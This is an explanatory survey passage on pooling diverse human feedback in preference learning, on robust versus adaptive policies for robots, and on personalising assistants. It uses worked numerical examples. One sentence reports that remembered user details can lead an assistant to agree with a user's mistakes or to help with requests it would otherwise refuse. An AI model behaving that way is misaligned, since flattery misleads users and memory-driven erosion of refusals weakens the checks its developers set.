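The argument starts from the fact that choices reveal only differences between scores. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores leaves its choices unchanged, so it shouldn't change the final ranking either. A rule that favours the worst-off group fails this test. Suppose the majority scores x at 1 and y at 0, while the minority scores x at 0 and y at 4. The lowest score is 0 for both options, so they tie. Adding 10 to the minority's scores makes x win, but adding 10 to the majority's instead makes y win.

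An average passes because each addition raises both options equally. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums pass, and counting each person equally gives the ordinary average. The proof covers rules that use only the scores of the option in question, so it doesn't rule out measuring each group's loss relative to its own best option, the idea behind the regret criterion in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026).

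### What anonymous choices leave out

Anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to show which option is better on average. The 51.7% in the example could also come from a population where everyone prefers x by 0.07 units. x would then be better on average, but no number of choices between x and y would let the developer tell the two populations apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this result, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to a wider range of ways people might choose.

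Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much benefit can be lost by training on everyone's feedback. Suppose benefits run from 0 to 1, and a user choosing between an option worth 0 and one worth 1 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Then any training method that gets one comparison per user will, for some populations, achieve only about 40% of the best possible average benefit. This is a worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller.

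Recording which choices came from the same person would help. If each user compared x and y twice, with independent chances of error, 37% of users in the 70/30 population would choose x both times, compared with 27% in the uniform population. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of choices like these to estimate how much users disagree, then correct the training formula. The correction is approximate, and in the 70/30 example the corrected equation has several solutions, some of which rank x higher and others y.

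When someone ranks several responses, the ranking also records several choices by the same person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of preference learning, reports a proof that developers need rankings of at least three responses to identify hidden types of annotator.

A developer who knows the user types can go further and ask a representative of each type about every pair. Take a panel of ten, with seven people from the majority and three from the minority. The odds of a unanimous vote for x over a unanimous vote for y are the product of the members' individual odds:

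(e¹)⁷ × (e⁻⁴)³ = e⁻⁵, or about 1 to 148.

The exponent is the sum of everyone's preferences, so unanimous votes favour whichever option has the higher average. But this panel would be unanimous only about once in 10,000 comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any training formula of this direct kind can reliably find the best policy only if it discards every split vote. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but takes more computation.

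Another test of the unanimity method used Llama-3-8B, a language model, with three simulated types of user who liked different lengths of response. An ordinary pooled reward model agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs. The unanimity method raised this to 93.9%, a modest gain that required many more labels.

### The Sign Estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a correction that needs no information about annotators. Their Sign Estimator learns only which option people choose more than half the time, whereas an ordinary reward model learns to match how often they choose each option.

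This gives the right ranking if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that users who like x more than average by some amount are as common as users who like it less by the same amount. If the average preference is zero, the chances that two such opposite users choose x add up to 100%, so x wins half the time overall. Any average preference for x raises its share above half.

The 70/30 example isn't symmetric, since the majority is 1.5 units above the average and the minority is 3.5 units below. Because x still wins 51.7% of choices, the Sign Estimator also ranks it first and makes the same mistake as the ordinary model.

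The Sign Estimator corrects a different error, which arises when a reward model weighs several qualities at once. Suppose half of users give accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of −1, while the other half give accuracy 0 and brevity 1. The average weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity. Aouad and colleagues show that ordinary training gives more influence to people whose choices are less predictable, here the second group. If the responses vary equally in both qualities, the ordinary model gives brevity about a fifth of the weight it gives accuracy, while the Sign Estimator gives brevity no weight.

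One test of the Sign Estimator used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. A language model estimated each simulated person's preferences over 43,834 pairs of answers. The ordinary model differed from the population's average preference on about 12% of pairs, and the Sign Estimator differed on 8%. The simulated preferences weren't exactly symmetric, so the method can tolerate some asymmetry.

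The 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, in which the method predicted people's preferences better than ordinary training did. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, because nobody knows the true average benefit in real data.

### When is pooling harmless?

Pooling people's feedback does not harm the ranking when everyone would rank the responses in the same order, even if some people care more than others. This is often nearly true for questions with one correct answer.

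Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling can also work when people disagree about the order of responses, if the disagreement behaves like random noise. This means that opinions vary by the same amount for every response, and that opinions of one response are unrelated to opinions of another. The Pell Grant case fails this condition because the value of hearing about the grant varies far more between students than the value of most other advice.

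Pooling feedback causes fewer problems when preferences are weak, because the logistic curve is nearly straight in the middle. If everyone's preferences in the 70/30 example were half as strong, x would win 0.7σ(0.5) + 0.3σ(−2), or 47.1%, of comparisons, and the pooled model would correctly rank y first.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives a formula in which pooling everyone's feedback reduces benefit only where the training data misrepresent preferences that matter to the people the system serves.

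### Can anyone compare two people's preferences?

The case for y assumes that the minority's 4 units and the majority's 1 unit are on the same scale. Critics can object that choices show only how consistently people choose. Someone who picks y 98% of the time may care deeply about it or may just be decisive. If the minority loses only 1 unit from x but chooses four times as sharply, the data stay the same, but the average benefit of x becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the pooled model would have been right.

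Annotators differ in how consistent their feedback is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each annotator a separate level of consistency. The results of Shirali and Aouad and their colleagues assume one level for everybody. Asking for ratings doesn't avoid the problem, since *PEBS* (2026) reports that annotators use a 0-to-100 scale in different ways.

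One reply, from Aouad and colleagues, is to justify the average by citing a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society both choose consistently between gambles, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's preferences must be a weighted sum of individual ones. The theorem supports adding up benefits, but it doesn't show how to measure one person's unit of benefit against another's.

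Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose measuring strength of preference by how quickly people choose. In their model, evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the preference is strong. A 4-unit preference would take about half as long as a 1-unit preference on average, which would distinguish the 70/30 population from the uniform one. The method recovers the average preference even if each anonymous person makes only one choice.

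The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so it could make a cautious person look indifferent and a hasty person look passionate. The comparison problem remains in a different form. The team tested the method on simulated data and on choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, not on people reading an assistant's answers.

Refusing to compare people doesn't avoid the problem either, because a pooled reward model already weighs their preferences against each other through the Borda count. Developers who use one have chosen whose preferences count for more, whether or not they meant to. Some comparisons are easy, since few people would doubt that losing the chance to afford university matters more than reading an unwanted paragraph. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

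Developers can also choose a different aim. Kim et al. (2026), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, design a policy that reflects groups in proportion to their size. In the example, it would give x about 70% of the time and y about 30%. Shirali and colleagues favour the average, but accept that the choice of aim is social and political as well as technical.

Which group has the stronger preference matters only because everyone gets the same policy. If the assistant could tell the two groups apart, it could give x to the majority and y to the minority.

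## Is it better to prepare for every case or to adapt to each one?

Adapting is better when a system can easily, accurately and safely identify its device or user. Otherwise a fixed policy does better, and its developers must choose between good average performance and better performance for the device or user it serves worst.

Some made-up payoffs show how the choice works. Suppose every case belongs to one of two types, such as robots with new or worn motors, or users who want long or short answers. Type 1 makes up 80% of cases.

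| Action | Type 1 (80%) | Type 2 (20%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A developer who wants the best average over all devices and users solves

max_π E[J(π; d, u)],

and chooses A. A developer who wants the best worst case, known as the max–min objective, solves

max_π min_{d,u} J(π; d, u),

and chooses C.

An adaptive policy acts after it has received some evidence h about the case, such as the robot's recent movements or the user's answer to a question. If the evidence costs k to collect, the objective becomes

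max_π E[J(π(h); d, u)] − k.

Say the evidence costs 1 point and indicates the wrong type with probability q. The policy chooses A when the case looks like type 1 and B when it looks like type 2, so it earns an average of

0.8[10(1 − q) + 2q] + 0.2[10(1 − q)] − 1 = 9 − 8.4q.

This beats A only when q is below about 0.12. If the type stays the same for months, one identification covers many runs and adds almost nothing to each, but q must still be below about 0.24.

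A developer who cares most about the worst-served type can accept less accurate evidence. Type 2 receives 9 − 10q on average, which is more than C's 6 whenever q is below 0.3.

C is also safer if the estimated shares are wrong. If type 1 made up between 50% and 60% of cases, C would have the highest average of the three actions.

### Training on randomised devices

Engineers often prepare a policy for many devices by training it in simulation with domain randomisation, which sets the robot's mass, friction, motor strength and other properties at random within set ranges for each run. The policy doesn't receive these values, so it has to learn behaviour that works across the ranges. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites studies from 2016 to 2018 that used this method to move policies from simulation to real robots without further training.

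If ξ stands for the properties and μ for the distribution they come from, domain randomisation maximises

E_{ξ∼μ}[J(π; ξ)].

This is an average, so the policy can still do badly on a device that μ rarely produces. The policy may also be unsafe on common devices. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example in which every simulated environment is almost identical to the real one, yet the policy with the best average reward breaks a safety limit in the real environment.

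Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured the benefits and costs on two racing drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers. They trained some networks for a single drone, with each physical property varied by up to 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%. A general network trained on ranges wide enough to cover both drones. The small drone then flew a figure-eight course for 12 seconds at a time:

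| Network flying the 3-inch drone | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist, no randomisation | 46 | 5–7 |
| Specialist, 10% | 46 | 38–39 |
| Specialist, 20% | 43 | 35–36 |
| Specialist, 30% | 41 | 37 |
| General | 42 | 31 |

Without randomisation, the network performed very well in simulation but failed on the real drone. A little randomisation fixed this, but more made the drone slower. The general network flew both real drones, but on the small one it passed about a fifth fewer gates than the best specialist. In simulation, the specialists crashed in at least 99.8% of runs on the other drone, even with 30% randomisation, because the larger drone has about twice the thrust-to-weight ratio of the smaller one.

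Ferede and colleagues also tried giving the general network its recent states and commands, or even the drone's true physical properties. Neither clearly helped, which surprised them. They suggest that longer training might change the result.

In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone balanced an upright pendulum. Varying its mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10% during training lowered the average training reward from 428 to 398, but raised the average reward in 1,000 varied test runs from 440 to 643. The policy trained without variation scored about the same in training and in the test, so the test variation doesn't seem to have hurt its performance much. Randomised training may simply have produced a better way of balancing.

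Engineers also have to choose what to vary. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested this with vision-language-action models on real robots. Varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying the lighting, background or clutter, and varying everything together worked best. The camera result fits the large drops in performance that small camera shifts cause in policies trained from one viewpoint.

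Wide randomisation ranges make a policy cautious, but narrow ones may not cover the real device. Offline domain randomisation reduces this problem by fitting μ to recordings from the real robot before training starts.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Group-robust training replaces the average with a max–min objective over groups. Its best-known form, Group DRO, chooses the model h that solves

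min_h max_G R_G(h),

where R_G(h) is the model's average error on group G. For example, a model that learned from photographs of water birds over water may fail on a water bird standing on land. Group DRO treats such photographs as a separate group and works on whichever group currently has the highest error.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned users, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. While training the assistant, the method repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the assistant to raise that group's reward.

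The MaxMin-RLHF experiments used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42.0% of the minority's. An assistant trained with that reward model beat the original assistant in 55.1% of comparisons judged by the majority's tastes and 45.1% judged by the minority's. An assistant trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% and 60.0%, respectively.

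Part of that gap arises because the method learned its groups from data with an even mix of users. A single reward model trained on an even mix led to win rates of 56.0% and 52.0%. With only 50 test questions, the remaining difference could be chance. The researchers also told the method how many groups to look for, which a developer with real users wouldn't know.

Another weakness of max–min, which Shirali and colleagues pointed out, is that adding a constant to one group's scores can change the result. Measuring each group against its own best option avoids this.

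Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use a related measure. They divide the benefit a group would get from its own best fixed mix of options by the benefit it actually gets, so 1 means the policy benefits the group as much as that mix would. Their method takes the user's group memberships as input. It keeps a separate mix for each group, combines the mixes of all the groups a user belongs to, and adjusts them after that user's choice.

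The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups based on details such as age and coffee expertise. Each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison. With the method, the worst-served group scored 1.08 on average (lower is better), compared with 1.28 under a single policy trained on everyone's comparisons. Serving that group coffees at random gave 1.12, which was also better than the shared policy. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the data, so the gain may be smaller for groups chosen without looking at it.

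The result of any group-based method depends on which groups the developer lists. Suppose the payoff example has a small third type that nobody has noticed, for which A yields 10 and C yields 0. Protecting types 1 and 2 leads to C, which leaves type 3 worse off than ordinary training would. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. In any population of two or more groups, there is at least one group whose omission means that either ordinary training was already the best answer for the remaining groups, or some best answer for them serves the omitted group worse than ordinary training does.

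Even when a model is trained to protect listed groups, it may not protect them on new data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that a low training error for a minority group doesn't guarantee high accuracy for that group later, and that Group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example.

Gourabathina and colleagues therefore look for badly served cases without using group labels. Their method gives more weight to examples where an ordinary model assigned a low probability to the right answer, then makes a small correction to the model. On hospital records, it raised accuracy for the worst-served combination of race and gender by 6.1 percentage points, from 72.1%. On a second set of medical records, where accuracy was already 93.3%, the gain was only 0.9 points.

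Developers can also choose an objective between the average and the worst case. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, combine the scores r₁, …, r_N of N users with the formula

(1/α) log[(1/N) Σ exp(αr_i)].

The combined score approaches the average as α approaches zero, and the lowest score as α falls towards minus infinity. In the payoff example, A's combined score drops from 8 at α = 0 to 7.0 at α = −0.1 and 5.9 at α = −0.2, while C's stays at 6, so the developer switches from A to C when α is about −0.19.

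*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) divides a fixed budget for collecting feedback in a similar setting. It proves that maximising the average benefit can leave one group with almost nothing, even when another division would serve that group fully and still meet the other group's minimum. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead adjusts each group's weight according to how well the model has served it so far. This gave the fairest results of the methods compared and kept overall scores competitive, though the tests used only multiple-choice questions.

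### Inferring the hardware from recent motion

Researchers introduced rapid motor adaptation for legged robots in 2021. In simulation, a policy first learns to walk while receiving the true values of properties such as payload and friction. A second network then learns to estimate those values, or a compressed version of them, from the robot's recent states and commands. On the real robot, the policy receives these estimates instead. For example, if a leg moves less than usual after the same command, the estimated payload may rise, leading the policy to change the robot's gait.

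According to *DexFormer* (2026), variants of the method now control two-legged robots, robotic arms, and robotic hands that rotate objects. SPACE's online adapter works on the same principle but uses a linear formula instead of the networks.

Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, tested a recent version on the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that weighs 15.7 kg. Their network estimates the range of each joint and the weight of the trunk from 0.4 seconds of motion. They restricted the front right leg or loaded battery packs onto the robot's back, and ran ten trials for each change:

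| Change to the robot | Success without adaptation | Success with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Leg limited to 30% of its range | 20% | 80% |
| Leg limited to 10% of its range | 0% | 30% |
| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% |

Adaptation helped in every condition, but the robot still failed half the time with the heavier load. With the leg limited to 10%, it lasted about 4 seconds on average, ten times as long as identification normally takes, so slow identification is unlikely to be the main cause. A robot with an almost rigid leg may be hard to keep upright even when the estimate is right.

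The comparison policy received the description of a normal Go2 throughout. The experiment therefore shows how much a wrong description reduces performance, but not how the adaptive policy compares with a robust policy trained to walk without a description.

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) uses a policy that takes up to about 18 seconds of history as input, including earlier attempts that ended in a fall, instead of a separate estimate. The policy is trained to maximise its total reward over several attempts. In simulation, it was tested on ten commercial and research robots that were absent from its training. On a scale from 0 to 1 for progress towards a goal, it scored 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, while policies trained for each robot scored 0.99. A policy with a short memory scored 0.78, even though it received a description of each robot's geometry.

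In Li and colleagues' simulations, however, explicit estimates generally worked better than a policy that went straight from history to action. The results probably differ because LocoFormer covers a wider range of robots. Li and colleagues' robots all had the same basic body and differed mainly in joint range and weight, which a short movement can reveal. LocoFormer has to control robots with two legs, four legs or wheels, and a description of their geometry leaves out properties such as mass.

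Both methods also use domain randomisation. Li and colleagues trained with trunks from 3 kg lighter to 7 kg heavier than normal. Without that variety, the policy would have no suitable gait for an unusual load, however accurate the estimate. Adaptation can sometimes work slightly beyond the training range. For example, LocoFormer kept a robot walking with a locked knee, a fault its training didn't include.

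### A few policies for many users

A walking robot can record 50 measurements of its own motion every second, but a user may rate only a few dozen examples in total, often inconsistently. A separate policy for each user would therefore have very little training data, while a single policy for everyone would ignore their differences. Developers can instead sort users into a small number of clusters and train one policy per cluster.

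The number of clusters involves a trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose N people's favourite stopping distances for a delivery robot are spread evenly over a range of width w. Each person gives n answers, each with a random error of variance σ². If the developer splits the range into K equal clusters and uses the average answer in each, the mean squared error is about

w²/(12K²) + Kσ²/(Nn).

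The first term is the bias from treating different people alike, and it shrinks as K grows. The second is the variance from having fewer answers per cluster, and it grows with K.

With 30 people, a range of 1 m and a typical error of 50 cm per answer, the results are:

| Answers per person | One distance for all | Three clusters | One distance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 cm off | 15 cm off | 35 cm off |
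| 100 | 29 cm off | 10 cm off | 5 cm off |

With two answers each, full personalisation does worse than treating everyone the same, and three clusters halve the error. With 100 answers each, personalisation is best. (This assumes that the developer puts everyone in the right cluster, which is hard with only two noisy answers.)

Park and colleagues prove an upper bound with the same two parts for policies trained on human comparisons. The bound limits the total loss, so it shows the direction of the trade-off but not the best number of clusters.

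Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, argue that regulation gives robot makers another reason to keep the number of policies small. In the United States, powered leg exoskeletons for medical use are regulated devices that need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A maker could do this for three policies, but hardly for thousands.

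The PREC method learns from short recordings of robot motion that users label good or bad. It first trains a shared network on everyone's recordings, without the labels, to predict how the robot's state will change next. This teaches the network about the robot's motion without exposing it to labelling mistakes. PREC then alternates between assigning users to clusters and training a representative reward model for each cluster, much as MaxMin-RLHF does. A user's labels have full weight in that user's own cluster and 5% weight in the others, so a small cluster doesn't depend on only a few people's labels. Finally, PREC trains one policy per cluster from the existing recordings.

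Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking robots with 30 scripted users, who gave different weights to qualities such as stability and energy efficiency. Each user labelled 50 or 100 recordings. With three or five clusters and no labelling mistakes, PREC had the highest average satisfaction on every robot and the highest satisfaction among the worst-off 30% of users. The advantage largely remained when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

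On one of the robots, they also varied the number of labels per user. With 10 to 50 labels, the clusters generally did much better than a single policy or individual ones. With 500, individual policies had the highest average, as the bias–variance formula predicts. When labels were scarce, the single policy did surprisingly well for the worst-off users, perhaps because nobody could be put in the wrong cluster, but it fell behind as the number of labels grew.

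The scripted users probably made clustering easier than it would be in practice. On each robot, they all judged the motion by the same three qualities and differed only in how much weight they gave each one. Real people may care about things the researchers didn't think to include. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested PREC with real people or physical robots.

### When adaptation cannot work

Adaptation can't help if the case leaves no trace before the costly mistake. If the evidence h is equally likely for both types, then

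P(type 2 | h) = P(type 2) = 0.2.

A is still the best action on average, and the system has lost a point without learning anything. Ben's and Cara's robots are in this position until one of the owners says or does something about the pan. Brodkey and colleagues prove a similar limit for policies that use account details. If those details are unrelated to what people want, no method can guarantee a better worst-case result than a single policy for everyone.

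Evidence can also come too late. A robot may not know how full a closed container is before lifting it, and an estimate that takes 0.4 seconds is no use if the container tips over after 0.3 seconds. The robot can lift slowly until it has the estimate, which amounts to choosing C first and adapting afterwards.

C can remain the best choice even after some evidence is available, especially when the evidence suggests a rare type. At an error rate of 20%, half of the cases that look like type 2 are really type 1, so B earns no more than C on average. At a slightly higher error rate, C is better.

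In other cases, a system could identify its device or user only by doing something dangerous. LocoFormer can improve after a fall. Falling does no damage in simulation, but it could break a real humanoid or injure someone nearby. Kim and colleagues warn that a robot that learns preferences while in use may expose people to unsafe behaviour during early exploration, which is one reason they train on existing recordings.

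Even a small risk can outweigh the benefit of adapting. In the payoff example, perfect identification earns 9 points, one more than A. If the test that identifies the type has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an accident that loses 1,000 points, the expected loss is 1 point, which cancels the gain.

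## How does an assistant learn what one person wants, and what can go wrong?

An assistant learns what one person wants from what that person writes and chooses, and it fills the gaps with patterns from other people. In some tests with simulated preferences, this approach predicts choices much better than one reward model for everyone. The gains have been small with real people's feedback. Remembered details can lead an assistant to agree with a user's mistakes, or to help with requests it would otherwise refuse.

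### Notes about the user

The simplest method is to keep notes. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all save short statements from earlier conversations, such as "the user is vegetarian". According to Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, such systems usually add the notes to the instructions the model receives at the start of each conversation. If M_u is the user's set of notes and q is the new question, the model receives

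p = [M_u ‖ q],

where ‖ means that one text follows the other. A single note is enough to start personalising, and deleting it removes its effect from later conversations.

Many preferences never get into the notes because people seldom state them. Few users say that they like to see an example before a definition, so the assistant has to infer this from the answers they choose.

### What a few choices reveal

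Suppose 30% of users like detailed answers and the other 70% like short ones. When offered one of each, users who like detailed answers choose the detailed one 80% of the time, and the others choose it 20% of the time. With no data on a new user, the assistant's best guess is that the user likes short answers, which is right 70% of the time.

Bayes' rule shows how to update that guess. After n detailed choices in a row, the probability that the user likes detail is

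P(likes detail | n detailed choices) = 0.3 × 0.8ⁿ / (0.3 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.7 × 0.2ⁿ).

One detailed choice raises the probability from 30% to about 63%, two raise it to 87%, and three to 96%. Each detailed choice multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each short choice divides them by 4.

Three choices can reveal so much only because the assistant already has figures from other users for how common each taste is and how consistently people choose. If people who like detail chose the detailed option only 60% of the time, and everyone else chose it 40% of the time, three detailed choices would raise the probability that a person likes detail to just 59%.

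The calculation also assumes that the choices are independent. A user with a free evening might pick three detailed answers only because there is time to read them. Those three choices then provide little more evidence than one would, and the right probability is closer to 63% than to 96%.

Tastes also depend on the topic. Someone may want a full explanation of a blood test but one line on how long to boil an egg. After three medical questions, the assistant would be 96% sure that this user likes detail and would give a long answer to the egg question too. It could keep a separate estimate for each topic, but each estimate would be based on fewer choices.

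When two people share an account, their choices can cancel out. If one picks five detailed answers and the other picks five short ones, the estimate returns to 30% and both get short answers. More choices won't help unless the assistant can tell who is typing.

Old evidence makes an assistant slow to adjust when a user's taste changes. After ten detailed choices, the odds that the user prefers detail are about 450,000 to 1, and it would take ten short choices to bring the estimate back to 30%. An assistant can avoid this by allowing for change. Suppose it assumes a 5% chance, before each choice, that the user's taste has been redrawn at random from the population. Its estimate then never rises above about 99%, and three short choices lower it to about 20%.

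### A vector for each user

Real preferences have more than two types, and nobody knows in advance what the types are. One solution is to describe each user by a vector, a list of numbers that the system learns from that user's choices. Li, Lipton and Leqi's reward model r(x, y, u) works this way. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, give its training objective as maximising the average of

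α log P(choice | x, u) + (1 − α) log P(choice | x, u₀),

where u is the actual user and u₀ is a generic one. The first term fits the user's own vector, and the second teaches the model what people have in common. The number α sets the balance between them.

A new user has no vector yet, and fitting one takes further training. Variational preference learning avoids that training by using a second network to compute a vector directly from a few of the user's choices.

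### Shared reward functions with personal weights

Another method learns a few reward functions from everyone's choices and gives each user a personal mix of them:

r_u(x, y) = Σ_k w_uk φ_k(x, y).

Here φ_k is the k-th shared function and w_uk is the weight that user u gives it. Suppose φ₁ rewards thoroughness and φ₂ rewards brevity. A long answer scores 5 and 1 on them, and a short answer scores 2 and 4. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the long answer wins by 4.2 to 2.4. For a user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the short one wins by 3.4 to 2.2. (Functions learned from data may not have such clear meanings.)

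*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses weights that are never negative and add up to 1. A newcomer can start with the average user's weights. After the newcomer makes a few choices, the system fits their own weights without changing the shared functions, so it has only a handful of numbers to learn. In one version, the shared functions reward different things depending on the prompt, so the same weights can favour long answers on one topic and short ones on another.

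In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, the method predicted 91.6% of new users' choices after seeing ten choices from each. A model trained without personalisation predicted 55.4%. But the test defined preference only by length, with a majority of users always wanting the longer summary and a minority always wanting the shorter one. The system therefore had to learn only one yes-or-no fact about each person, much as in the Bayes example.

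*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta Reward Modeling, which learns the starting weights that are easiest to adapt to a new user. During training, it treats each existing user as new. It adjusts the shared starting weights w₀ to fit a tenth of the user's choices and tests the result on the other nine-tenths. It then changes w₀ and the shared functions so that the same small adjustment would have worked better.

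For a single choice, the adjustment is

w_u = w₀ + α(1 − p)[φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)],

where p is the probability that the model gave to the user's actual choice and α is the step size. Say w₀ is (0.5, 0.5), so the long and short answers above both score 3 and p is 50%. The user picks the short one. With α = 0.1, the weights become

(0.5, 0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 × (−3, 3) = (0.35, 0.65).

The short answer now scores 3.3 against the other answer's 2.4, and the predicted chance that the user will choose it rises to 71%. The weights change more when the user's choice had a low predicted probability (small p).

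Some users remain hard to predict after the adjustment. Cai and colleagues multiply each user's loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ), where τ is the median loss and γ controls how sharply the weight changes. Users whose loss is above the median therefore influence w₀ more, but the other users still affect it.

### Borrowing from similar users

Online shops recommend products by finding customers with similar histories. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to an assistant's answers. It builds a graph linking each user to the answers they chose or rejected. A neural network passes information along these links, so that users with similar tastes get similar vectors even if they have never judged the same answer. For example, two such users can be connected through a third who liked one answer that the first liked and another that the second liked.

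For a newcomer, the system first finds existing users who liked some of the same answers. It then checks how well each of them would have predicted the newcomer's choices:

γ_u = Σ log σ(s_ua − s_ub),

where s_ua is existing user u's predicted score for the answer that the newcomer chose, and s_ub the score for the one rejected. The newcomer's vector is an average of the existing users' vectors, weighted in proportion to exp(γ_u/κ), where κ controls how strongly the average favours the closest matches.

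When κ = 1, this is Bayes' rule again, with existing users in place of the two types. Suppose the newcomer has made eight choices. One existing user would have made each of them with probability 80%, and another with probability 50%. The first user then gets (0.8/0.5)⁸, or about 43, times as much weight as the second.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated users in two or four groups, each with a different priority, such as honesty or helpfulness. With four groups and 16 choices from each new user, it correctly predicted 61.6% of their other choices, compared with 55.7% for a pooled model. A model given each user's group did no better, at 61.3%, so the method had found the groups. Accuracy was probably low in both cases because the language model used to score the answers was small.

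### Does personalisation work for real people?

All these methods have beaten a pooled model in some test, but by very different amounts:

| Test on new users | Source of the preferences | Pooled model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, summaries | A rule based on length | 55.4% | 91.6% |
| Choi and colleagues, four groups | Simulated users | 55.7% | 61.6% |
| Choi and colleagues, two groups | Simulated users | 62.8% | 63.9% |
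| Cai and colleagues, summaries | 40 human annotators | 67.8% | 69.0–69.6% |
| Cai and colleagues, conversations | 1,287 human participants | 64.2% | 64.9–65.2% |

The higher figures for Meta Reward Modeling come from a newer underlying model than most of its competitors used, so its lower figures give a fairer comparison. On the conversation data, where each person took part in about six conversations, most of the other personalised methods did no better than the pooled model. The weighted mixture from *PAL* scored 61.5% across old and new users, about three points below the pooled model.

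In the conversation test, accuracy for the tenth of people with the worst results was about 38%, which is worse than guessing. Part of this is probably chance. If each person had ten test pairs and the model had a 65% chance of getting each pair right for everyone, the unluckiest tenth would still average about 37%. The figure therefore doesn't prove that the method works poorly for a particular group of people.

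A study by Dong and colleagues helps explain why the gains vary so much. It compared eight methods on three sets of preferences. *P-SOUPS* is synthetic, and its users want opposite levels of expertise, amounts of information and styles, so they disagree about nearly every pair. *Personal-LLM* uses eight existing reward models as simulated users, and at least one of them dissents on 87% of pairs. The third set contains human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts from the five busiest annotators, who disagreed about 49% of the pairs.

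When users disagreed strongly, the best method beat the worst by up to 36%. Learning a vector for each user worked best on all three sets. Training a separate reward model for each user came second, by up to 6%, but it had far more data per person than an ordinary assistant could collect. On the real summaries, nearly all the methods performed about equally because there was less disagreement to learn from.

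The exception was a method that put three of the user's most relevant past choices in the prompt and asked a language model to predict the next one. It did little better than guessing on any of the sets. The study used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, so the poor results may be due more to that model than to the method.

In *Personal-LLM*, personalisation mattered most for one simulated user who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate reward model captured this user's preferences, the learned vector captured them only partly, and the pooled model failed to capture them. So the method that did best on average was not the best for the user with the most unusual tastes.

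Group preference optimisation trains a network to predict a person's choices from a few earlier ones. It was the best method for newcomers to *Personal-LLM*, and with 30 to 300 comparisons from each newcomer, it performed almost as well as individual models trained on full data. On *P-SOUPS*, it failed to learn people's preferences and didn't improve with more data.

### Practising on 1,000 simulated people

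Learning is harder for an assistant that offers help unasked, since a badly timed interruption may lead the user to switch it off before it has learned anything. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to give such an assistant a better start. They used a language model to write a week's activities for each of 1,000 fictional people based on US census statistics. The simulated people then reacted to about 100,000 offers of help and explained what they would have preferred.

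The team trained a small model on these reactions, organised into five kinds of preference: timing, priorities, how much the assistant may do alone, style, and how its behaviour should change with the setting. The model then adapts to its actual owner on the phone by steering, which changes its internal activity and leaves its weights alone. For each kind of preference k, the phone computes

v_k = (average activity for text describing the wanted behaviour) − (average activity for rejected replies),

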